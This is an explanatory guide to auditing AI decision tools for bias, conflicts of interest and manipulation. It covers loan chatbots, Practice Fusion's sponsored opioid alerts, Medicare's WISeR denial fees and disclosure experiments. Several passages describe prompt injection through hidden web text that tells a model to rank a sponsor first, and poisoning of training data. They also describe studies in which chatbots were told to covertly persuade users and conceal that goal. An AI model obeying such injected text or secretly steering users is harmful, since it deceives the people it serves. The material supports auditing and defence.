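# Bias, manipulation and conflicts of interest in AI decision tools: how to detect, audit and contest them

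## How an AI decision tool produces advice and where influence enters

An AI decision tool is software that uses statistical or machine-learned models to make, recommend or rank choices about people, money, products or policy. Insurers use such tools to sort medical claims, employers use them to screen job applicants, and shoppers ask chatbots which headphones to buy. Organisations often buy these tools from outside vendors. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of lenders had adopted AI in 2024, and that 63% of those adopters relied on third-party products.

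The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose main duties begin in January 2027, writes a narrower definition into law. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes a prediction, ranking, score or recommendation, if that output materially influences a decision about someone's education, work, housing, credit, insurance (including the adjudication of claims), health care or essential public services. It excludes advertising and "differentiated product recommendations". It also exempts general chatbots that are not marketed or configured for such decisions, provided their terms of use forbid using them that way. The act therefore covers a model that approves loans but may well not cover a chatbot that recommends them. The harm to a borrower can be much the same in both cases, so an auditor should not assume that a tool outside the act is harmless.

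The simplest kind of tool is a scoring formula. An insurer might add points to a claim for a high bill and for a provider with many past disputes, then send every claim above 70 points to a reviewer. A person chooses these weights, and anyone can check the total. In a machine-learned tool, a training procedure sets the weights. The developer collects past cases with known outcomes (repaid or defaulted, hired or rejected), and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then uses a new applicant's details to calculate a probability, which a cut-off or a ranking turns into advice.

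A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Its developer then tunes it on examples and ratings of good answers. When someone uses the model, it receives one long text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and any documents the surrounding software has fetched. It then generates an answer piece by piece. The same kind of model can be used in place of a credit officer. Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models an applicant's income, loan amount, debt ratio and a few other details, listed the nine standard reasons for refusing a mortgage, and asked for one line with a decision and one with the reasons.

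### One bad recommendation, five possible causes

Suppose a comparison website runs a chatbot that recommends personal loans. A borrower wants $10,000 over three years, and two fictional lenders, Alder and Birch, would accept her. Alder charges 7.5% a year, so she would repay about $11,200. Birch charges 10.5%, so she would repay about $11,700. The chatbot recommends Birch. Influence could have entered at any of five points and cost her the same $500.

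One place influence can enter is the tool's goal. A tool needs a number to predict or maximise, and no recorded number captures "the best loan for this person". The developer therefore picks a stand-in, perhaps the chance that the borrower completes the application or the commission the site earns when she does. Both stand-ins favour Birch, which has the shorter form and pays the larger commission, but neither measures what she repays. Suresh and Guttag call problems that arise in choosing such proxies measurement bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019). A site can also sell places in its ranking without using AI. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the loan comparison site LendEDU had promised objective rankings while giving higher places to companies that paid for them. LendEDU agreed to a settlement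 that included a $350,000 payment.

The training data may be skewed even when the tool's goal is sound. If the site's sales staff spent years steering borrowers from certain postcodes towards Birch, a model that learns from those records will continue to do so. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which can occur even when the data describe the past accurately. Amazon had a similar problem with a CV-screening model that systematically disadvantaged women. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) opens its argument for disclosure with that case. Such bias can arise without anyone intending it, but someone could also skew the data deliberately. For example, a firm working for Birch might commit data poisoning by filling the forums from which the developer gathers training text with praise for Birch.

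The operator can also influence the advice with a single line in the system prompt, such as one telling the model to mention Birch first whenever several loans would suit. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes system prompts as mostly confidential, ranked above the user's own words, and open to instant change by a text edit. xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week of July 2025, adding and deleting instructions about politically incorrect claims. An audit may therefore reveal little about how the same tool behaves a few days later.

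The operator does not always see the whole prompt. The model's developer, the company that deploys it and sometimes further developers each add a layer, and *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of them can see only their own. The study tested six commercial models with 50 demographic descriptions. Moving the same fact about a person from the user's message into the system prompt changed how the models described groups of people, and could push their rankings in resource-allocation tasks further from the baseline. An operator who adds a note about the audience could cause such a shift unintentionally.

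Settings also control what a tool asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had one model ask a simulated shopper a single question and a second model recommend a product based on the answer. The second model was not told which product was sponsored. When Li instructed the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and skip its rival's, the sponsored product was recommended in 70% of 40 test cases, compared with 40% when the questions were neutral. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but asked the model to stay helpful, had no effect. The shoppers were synthetic and the harmful instruction was explicit, so the experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible, but not that any shop uses it.

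Influence can also enter through the material the tool reads when someone uses it. The loan chatbot fetches current rates and reviews from the web. In an attack called prompt injection, Birch's page might include text, invisible to human visitors, instructing any language model to rank Birch first. Developers intend fetched text to have the lowest authority of anything in the model's input, but Neumann and colleagues note in the 2025 study that models often struggle to follow complex constraints, particularly in long conversations. A cruder method is to post favourable reviews, which a chatbot would repeat in its summary. According to the FTC, 90% of 126 Trustpilot reviews of LendEDU came from employees, their families and friends or other associates, and all of those gave five stars.

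Last, the page that displays the results may favour Birch even if the model ranked Alder first. It may show Birch in a large box marked "fastest approval", list Alder under "other options", and omit the total cost. A chatbot can similarly favour one option through its wording. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) sorts commercial influence by how hidden it is, from openly mentioning a product, to framing information, to redirecting behaviour, to slowly shaping preferences. The paper cites evidence that users often fail to notice advertisements woven into a model's answers.

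The borrower sees the same sentence in all of these cases. To tell them apart, an auditor needs the design documents, the training records, the system prompt in use at the time, a log of the fetched pages and a copy of the screen. The answer may not even show whether anything went wrong. Li built a case in which two simulated shoppers truthfully told the assistant that comfort mattered more to them than battery life, and both received the same recommendation. The recommended product was clearly the better one for the first shopper (0.80 against 0.53 on Li's scale of usefulness) but clearly the worse one for the second (0.53 against 0.76), because she most valued a feature the assistant had never asked about.

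### Bias, conflict of interest, capture and manipulation

Bias is a systematic tilt in a tool's outputs, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the chatbot is biased if it regularly sends people to Birch who would do better with Alder.

A conflict of interest is an arrangement in which whoever builds, pays for or runs the tool gains from advice that is worse for the person it serves or judges. The website has a conflict of interest from the day it signs a commission deal with Birch, even if the chatbot goes on recommending Alder. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this point about chatbot developers who profit from keeping users engaged. Correcting one bad behaviour leaves the conflict in place, since the developer makes the next decision under the same incentive. An auditor also cannot infer from a conflict that a sponsored recommendation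 is bad advice, since the sponsored product was the best one in 16 of Li's 40 cases.

A tool is captured when a party with a stake in its outputs controls its criteria, data or wording. Birch would have captured the chatbot if Birch's staff had written the site's definition of a "suitable borrower". Something similar happened at the health-records company Practice Fusion, where a drug maker helped shape the pain-treatment alerts shown to doctors. Manipulation is deliberately steering a tool's outputs, or steering its users through those outputs, without their knowledge. Birch's hidden web text would manipulate the tool, and the site's secret instruction would manipulate the borrower. Steering that the site openly declares is not manipulation in this sense, though it may still be bias.

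### Three sources of opacity

Outsiders can rarely see which of these has happened. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity because each calls for a different remedy. The sources are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the lack of technical knowledge among most of the people a tool affects, and the complexity of models that learn from data at scale.

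Publishing the code would end the secrecy around the insurer's points formula, because the code contains every weight. It would reveal much less about the loan chatbot, showing only which model the site uses, how it fetches pages, and perhaps the system prompt, if the site stores it in the code. The training data and the model's parameters are stored elsewhere.

Publication alone does not help a borrower who cannot read code. She needs someone with no stake in the answer to read it for her. Publication also does very little about complexity, because the behaviour of a learned model depends on its parameters, often billions of them, and the effect of each depends on the others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the training of neural networks with complex systems in nature, which are hard to understand because they depend on small initial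 differences, feed back on themselves and respond to context. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's scheme to cases in which the system under oversight adapts to the oversight, where disclosure also falls short.

Cofone and Strandburg think that people overstate complexity as an obstacle to disclosure. The developer chose to use a complex model, often for a small gain in performance, and can still disclose what the model optimises and what data went into it. They are equally sceptical of the usual arguments for secrecy, that applicants would game an open system and that competitors would copy it. The loan example supports them, at least on gaming. Learning that the chatbot maximises commission gives a borrower most of the information she needs, but she cannot use it to get a loan she does not deserve.

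### Why a tilt shows only across many cases

A tilt is a pattern in how a tool treats comparable cases, so even an expert can learn almost nothing about it from a single recommendation of Birch. The tool may have recommended Birch because the borrower said she needed the money by Friday.

In the mortgage experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran 8,373 real applications through each of the four models twice. They kept the applicant's finances the same and changed only the description of the neighbourhood, which gave its share of minority residents and its relative income. They kept the relative incomes closely matched. For applications from majority-Hispanic areas of New York, one model refused 54.7% when given the real neighbourhood description and 34.0% when given that of a mostly White one. As many as 34 of every 55 refusals could therefore have happened with either description, and an applicant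 who is refused can't tell whether hers was one of them.

Smaller biases take more cases to detect. Another of the models refused 46.8% of applications for majority-Black areas in Georgia, against 45.5% of the matched applications, or one extra refusal in about 77. An auditor comparing two unmatched groups of applicants would need roughly 23,000 people in each to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The experiment detected it with fewer than 1,209 pairs because each application served as its own comparison. Outsiders seldom have even that many cases, since a tool's results are spread across many people who never meet. As Cofone and Strandburg observe, often only the operator can evaluate those results together.

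The mortgage experiment used a swap test, in which the auditor runs the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's group or the sponsor's name, and compares the outputs. The results depend on how the auditor sets up the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. They found no demographic effect that remained after statistical correction, but listing a candidate first helped as much as any demographic difference they measured.

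A swap test needs only inputs and outputs, which makes it a black-box audit. A white-box audit also examines the model's parameters and internal computations. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no difference in a model's mortgage decisions between names associated with Black and with White applicants. However, amplifying the racial signal inside the model could reverse almost all of its decisions, mainly in one direction.

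A tool's output does not reveal what caused it, so an auditor does best to start outside the tool, by asking who gains from its advice and who controls it. The answers indicate which way the advice might be biased, and so what to test for. The auditor can then check the labels, explanations and human reviewers that the operator offers as reassurance, because they are easy to check and may turn out to reveal little. After that, the auditor tests for unfair treatment of groups, for tampering, and for favour towards a sponsor, the maker or the tool's own opinions. The tests a case requires determine how much access the auditor needs and who would be independent enough to have it. A person who has already lost a loan or a job must contest the decision with far less evidence than an auditor would have, and whoever hears the appeal has to judge how much an audit can establish about one case.

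## Tracing who gains from the tool's advice

The auditor first lists everyone who pays for the tool, owns it, supplies part of it or configures it, and notes what each party's income depends on. This step requires no access to the model. For the loan chatbot, the list includes the comparison website, the two lenders, Alder and Birch, the company that supplies the language model, and any consultant who wrote the system prompt. It also includes the website's owners, because an investor with a stake in both the site and Birch would profit twice.

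The auditor can rank the list by asking who would lose money if the tool gave the opposite advice. Suppose Birch pays the site $300 for each completed loan and Alder pays $100. Each time the chatbot sends a borrower to Alder instead of Birch, the site loses $200 and Birch loses a customer. The model's developer loses nothing, because it charges the same whichever lender the chatbot recommends. The auditor can put the developer near the bottom of the list, unless it also sells advertising in its chatbots.

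The auditor then finds out who chose each of the criteria, the thresholds and the wording, who employed them, and when they made the choice. For example, a claims manager might have set the 70-point cut-off in the insurer's formula because it produced as many cases as the reviewers could handle each week, or a finance director might have set it to meet a savings target. The code would be the same either way, so the auditor has to look for the reason in emails and minutes.

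Contracts and sponsor agreements show who pays and what they get for it, and a fee formula shows which answers earn money. Change logs show who altered a criterion and when, so the auditor can compare those dates with the dates of commercial deals. Budgets are easy to overlook, but it matters whether a sponsor's payment came from its research or marketing department. The vendor's sales presentations also matter, because the vendor may have used them to tell a paying client what the tool would do for sales. If the operator refuses to hand over a document or never kept it, the auditor should record that.

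### An alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion made health-records software that could show doctors alerts about a patient's care while they decided on treatment. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations. The US Department of Justice's press release on the settlement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, explains how the alerts came about.

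Practice Fusion admitted asking a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Both companies believed the alert would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which is why Practice Fusion had promoted it to the opioid maker as a good return on investment.

The government also alleged that drug companies paying for "sponsorship" helped select the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when a doctor would see it, and in some cases drafted its text. The civil settlement covered thirteen other sponsored arrangements. According to the government, the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, and doctors wrote many prescriptions between 2014 and 2019 after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. It did not estimate how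 many of those prescriptions the doctors would have written anyway. Apart from the conduct Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, these remain allegations on which no court has ruled.

This capture did not require a complicated model. A doctor could not have detected it from the alert, which could look like ordinary medical advice even if a sponsor had chosen the guideline behind it. She also saw alerts only for her own patients, so she could not tell whether a different guideline would have produced fewer alerts nationwide. Checking the software's official certification would not have helped either. The government alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained the certification by concealing that several versions lacked required features.

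The scheme came to light through a federal investigation. The US Attorney's Office in Vermont ran the criminal case, with support from the FBI and the health department's inspector general. The Department did not say what first drew investigators to the company. The central facts in its account are a payment, the budget it came from and a sales pitch, all of which investigators with legal powers can uncover much more easily than a doctor can.

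Practice Fusion paid about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and agreed to about $118.6 million in civil settlements. It also had to publish documents about its conduct on a website and retain an independent oversight organisation, which must review and approve any sponsored alert before the company can use it. Approval in advance protects patients better than an audit after the prescriptions have gone out, but it works only if the company correctly identifies which alerts are sponsored. The company also retains the overseer itself, which could give the overseer a conflict of interest.

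### Medicare's fee for a denial

Unlike the secret interest in the Practice Fusion case, the fee formula in the second case is public. It concerns Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, which is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). On January 1, 2026, CMS began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies there now use AI to review requests for certain procedures. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

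*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes how this affected Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma. For several years he had driven to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection, one of the 13 services in the pilot. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval first. He had to come back about a month later, and the two trips took ten hours of driving.

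CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula for the company's fee:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is roughly the average amount Medicare has recently paid when a patient in that state had the procedure. The discount is the share of claims for the procedure that Medicare's regular contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the new company should not earn money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for the quarter. For a procedure with a benchmark of $2,060 and a discount of 3%, a company with a good score would earn about $500.

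The company earns this fee only when it denies a request (CMS says "non-affirms") or rejects a claim. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, contrasts this with the regular contractors, which CMS pays based on the cost of their pre-payment reviews. The decision mainly found that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before the pilot took effect.

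CMS had reasons for paying this way. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), it pointed out that doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by billing for more, including care that patients do not need. It cited estimates that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. A complete list of interests therefore includes those of the doctors, which the auditor should keep in mind when reading their complaints about denials. CMS also cited an evaluation of an earlier approval scheme for ambulance rides, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That result supports prior approval in general, but offers little evidence about reviewers who earn money by denying requests.

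The same document required applicants to disclose their financial interests and show that their ownership would not create a clear conflict of interest. It also barred them from selling anything to doctors in return for a decision. These rules would apply to a company that owned a chain of pain clinics, for example, but they don't address the conflict that CMS itself created with the fee.

The formula's history also shows why auditors need change logs. In 2025, CMS told applicants that it would adjust fees for quality once a year and hold payment for up to a year if a doctor resubmitted a request. The current guide specifies a quarterly adjustment and a wait of at least 120 days after each quarter. CMS revised the payment method on December 23, 2025, nine days before the pilot began, according to the guide's version history.

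### Denials, delays and letters

Much of what outsiders know about WISeR in practice comes from a public-records lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF's list of the released records is a good guide to what an auditor should ask for. It includes the companies' applications and agreements with CMS, the guidebook CMS used to select the companies, CMS's guide to quality scores and audits, weekly status reports and doctors' survey responses.

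*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented roughly the first thousand pages of records. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The National Law Review reported that reviewers in Texas approved 62% of requests at first review, compared with a national average of 92% in traditional Medicare. Private insurers denied between 12% and 18% of standard requests last year, according to an analysis by the health-policy group KFF reported in 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026).

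Texas's 38% denial rate is strikingly high, but it does not prove that the fee caused the denials. CMS chose these procedures because it considered them prone to waste, so a careful reviewer with no stake in the answer might also deny more of them than usual. Companies can also deny a request because of missing paperwork, which is likely to be common in a new programme, and a doctor may then correct the form and win approval. According to EFF, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, even though this was against its financial interest.

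The delays are better documented. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. The agency told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It warned Innovaccer that it might withhold payment because the company had missed an extended deadline for its online portal.

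The letter to Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington, is the most relevant to the fee. CMS had received several complaints from doctors, and some decision letters had arrived blank or with parts missing. The agency also cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about Virtix's compliance with the pilot's rules. The records contain no written reply from Virtix. Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews.

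A rushed launch explains the backlogs better than the fee does, because the company earns nothing from unanswered requests. The backlogs can still hurt patients. In an April survey that Hanson cites, Washington hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The letters do not show how individual patients fared.

### How much the safeguards reduce the incentive

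CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* answers the charge that CMS pays companies to deny care. Software alone may approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. CMS audits the decisions and reduces the fee of a company that scores badly. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for this extra work and earns at most one fee for it. If a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, the company loses the fee, even if CMS has already paid it.

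These are real safeguards, and the possible effect of each can be estimated. If the company's fee is $500 per denial, and doctors or patients appeal 10% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, the company loses its fee in 8% of cases. It can then expect $460 for each denial.

Nobody outside the programme can yet replace those invented rates with WISeR's own. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, published by Becker's, quotes lawmakers complaining that CMS has not released comprehensive data. The nearest figures come from other insurers. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* describes an analysis by Archelle Georgiou, a physician and former health-care executive. In the limited data Georgiou found, patients and doctors appealed 7% of denials and won two-thirds of those appeals. Applying those rates raises the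 expected fee to about $477. A 2018 government report on Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, found that 75% of appeals succeeded, which would make the expected fee $474.

| Illustration, starting from a $500 fee | Expected fee per denial |
|---|---|
| Invented rates: 10% appeal, 80% of them win | $460 |
| Other insurers' rates: 7% appeal, two-thirds of them win | $477 |
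| Other insurers' rates, with the lowest quality score | $429 |
| Other insurers' rates, after 40% of denials (an invented rate) turn into approvals on resubmission | $286 |
| The company approves the request | $0 |

Appeals make little difference to the fee because so few people appeal, and WISeR may discourage appeals further. A doctor can't appeal the denial of an advance request. She can appeal only if she performs the procedure anyway, bills Medicare, and has the claim rejected. If the patient goes without the procedure, there is nothing to appeal and the company keeps its fee.

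The quality score makes little difference either. A company that falls from the best band to the worst loses 10% of its fees, which it could recover with about 111 extra denials for every 1,000 it already makes. Corrective action plans, withheld payments and expulsion from the pilot are stronger threats, since the pilot runs until the end of 2031. These threats work only if CMS detects incorrect denials, so its audits matter more than the quality score.

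Resubmissions could matter much more than appeals, because they are free to the patient and don't require treatment first. But an approval cancels the company's fee for the earlier denial only if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of that denial. After that, CMS treats the request as new for payment purposes, and the company keeps the fee.

A denial also costs the company more to process than an approval. Suppose the clinician's time and the later correspondence add $100. Wrongly denying a request would then save the company money unless it expected to lose more than 80% of such cases on resubmission or appeal. It might lose that many if doctors fight hardest for their clearest cases. An auditor can't tell from the average reversal rate, which includes correct denials as well as wrong ones. The auditor needs the reversal rate for wrong denials alone, and can estimate it by having independent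 clinicians review a random sample of denials, then checking how many of those they judge wrong were reversed.

The fee also rises with the price of the procedure, so the incentive is greatest for the most expensive care. A doctor becomes exempt from review once a company has approved at least 90% of ten or more of her requests. The company makes those decisions, and it earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests. If it denies two out of ten and the denials stand, she stays subject to review and the company can still earn fees from her requests.

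On balance, the safeguards reduce the incentive but don't remove it. CMS could remove it by paying the same amount for every review, whatever the outcome, but the companies would then have less reason to look for waste. In July, the Senate voted along party lines not to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

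### A withdrawn rule for investment firms

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" that would have required brokers and investment advisers to identify where their software put the firm's interests ahead of a client's, and then eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Critics, including two SEC commissioners, objected that the rule was so broad that it could apply to an ordinary spreadsheet. They also objected that firms could no longer deal with a conflict by disclosing it, as securities law usually allows.

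The first objection is partly right. No firm can investigate every formula it uses, so an auditor should begin with the parties who would lose money if the advice changed. The second objection is weaker when the client cannot act on the disclosure. A borrower who reads that the loan site "may receive commission" still doesn't know that Birch will cost her $500 more.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026), a law firm's advice to investment advisers, predicts that examiners will now ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its tool, and how it kept decisions in clients' best interests. Those questions could still expose a conflict, but an examiner who starts with competence may accept a tool that was thoroughly tested but pursues the wrong goal. Proskauer also recommends that firms document any change to what a tool optimises, and an auditor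 should ask for that record first.

### Warning signs that decide what to test

The clearest warning sign is a company that is paid more when its tool gives a particular answer. For a tool like those in WISeR, the auditor should compare denial rates for cheap and expensive procedures. Clinicians who do not know the original decisions should then review a sample of both. If the company wrongly denies expensive procedures more often than cheap ones, the payment terms are a likely cause.

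If a sponsor helped choose the guidelines, triggers or text, the auditor can apply a guideline the sponsor did not choose to the same patients and count how many alerts disappear. With a chatbot, the auditor can swap the sponsor's name for a rival's and check whether the advice changes. If a criterion changed shortly after a commercial deal was signed, it makes sense to run the same past cases through the versions before and after the change.

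Some signs suggest problems other than sponsor influence. If nobody can justify a threshold, or if a data field such as a postcode may stand in for race or income, the auditor should test how the tool treats different groups. If the tool reads web pages or documents written by the people it ranks, the auditor should test for tampering, even if the operator has no conflict of interest.

Operators often answer questions about their interests by pointing to a human reviewer, as CMS does. The auditor should then find out who pays that reviewer, how long each case gets, and how often the reviewer overrules the tool.

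## Checking what labels, explanations and human reviewers reveal

An operator with a conflict of interest can still offer three reassurances: the site labels its sponsors, the tool gives reasons for its advice, and a person signs off on the decision. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that all three exist, but will need longer to find out whether any of them would reveal bias, because the tool can keep favouring Birch with all three in place.

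### A "Sponsored" label on a chatbot's advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the most familiar of these safeguards. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, which the readers expected to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five language models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

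Placing sponsored books first had little effect on its own. When they appeared at the top of the search results, 22.4% of readers chose one. When the chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

Another group talked to the same persuasive chatbot after a warning that it would promote some of the books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled group. The drop was not statistically significant, but this does not show that labels have no effect, because the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 12 points. Even a fall of 12 points would have left almost half the readers choosing a sponsored book.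 The comparison is also slightly imperfect because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

The chatbot's tactics help explain why. It praised the sponsored books, but it also described the others flatly and added caveats to them. Those last two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did, though the link may not be causal because the models chose their own tactics. A label on the sponsored book gives the reader no reason to doubt a lukewarm description of the book next to it. Similarly, a borrower who sees "Sponsored" beside Birch may still believe a remark that Alder can be slow with paperwork.

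After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average for the unlabelled persuasive chatbot was only 17.9%, mainly because just 22.3% of participants reported any steering. About 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

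The average rose only to 35.1% when the labels were visible, which is odd because participants could have named the labelled books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the question about bias. If so, the score understates how much they noticed. Auditors who run a similar survey should ask separately whether users saw the label and whether they think the sponsorship affected the advice.

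Another group talked to a chatbot instructed to hide that it was persuading them. Their detection score fell to 9.5%, but only 40.7% of them chose a sponsored book. Both figures fell because the tactics that sway readers also make the promotion easier to notice. To stay discreet, the models wrote less one-sidedly. They gave sponsored books 29 more words than the others, down from 67 more. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes less often and almost stopped describing the other books flatly. Together, the differences in tactics and language account for about nine-tenths of the fall in sponsored choices. An operator therefore loses some sales by hiding the promotion, though readers who used the discreet chatbot still chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance.

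Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Then the researchers told them which books were sponsored and why. About 5% of the people in each persuasion group changed their minds and took the dollar, including the group that had seen labels throughout. Some people in that group evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the label.

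The books were cheap, and participants had agreed not to look them up elsewhere. Someone borrowing $10,000 might check more carefully, so the percentages may not apply to loans. An auditor can still use the method by sending the loan chatbot several hundred requests with the label switched on and off, and counting the words and caveats it gives each lender. If the text doesn't change, any protection has to come from the borrower's reaction to the label. Measuring that reaction takes an experiment with users, and detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who choose Birch would need nearly 400 people per version.

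### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a much franker disclosure. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. They rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

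The first group saw no notice, and their support rose by 12.6 points on average. The second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the content as AI-generated, and their support rose by 13.1 points. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

The notice about AI failed because people already knew they were talking to one. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98% or 99% said they had talked to an AI. People hadn't missed the notice, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. This null result is firmer than the one for the "Sponsored" label, because a test Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had planned ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

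This notice closely resembles what EU law now requires. Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It does not require them to reveal who pays for the advice or what the system prompt contains. The loan site could comply with one line at the top of the chat and never mention Birch's commission, although other consumer laws may require more. Compliance is worth recording, but an auditor cannot infer from it whether the advice is tilted.

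The franker disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, while the label and warning in the book experiment removed about a seventh of the sponsored choices above the 20% expected by chance. The franker disclosure most likely worked better because the people discussing policy could read the chatbot's method before it was used on them. They reported arguing back more and feeling more manipulated. The book readers knew that the chatbot would promote some books, but they did not see its sales instructions.

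The setting may also matter, because many people already have views on public policy to argue from, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has little to go on except the descriptions. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on how much people had supported the policy beforehand, which counts against this explanation. Showing shoppers a chatbot's sales instructions would separate the two explanations, but neither team did this. An auditor who has the system prompt could run that experiment on the loan site.

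Franker disclosures may help less outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A disclosure that quotes an instruction to conceal a goal comes close to that, but a company drafting its own notice would more likely write that it "may receive compensation from partners". The auditor should therefore compare the disclosure with the system prompt and the sponsor contracts, and check that a borrower could learn from it who pays, which answer earns the money, and what the chatbot does about it.

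### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. All the estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

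Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the figures. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict appeared in large type under their advice suggested $24.16. Students who read that disclosure discounted the advice by roughly $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

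The jars were a flawed test because most people underestimated what was in them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000, and advisers without a conflict were about right. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average. When advisers had to disclose the conflict by hand in writing, the average rose to $255,394.

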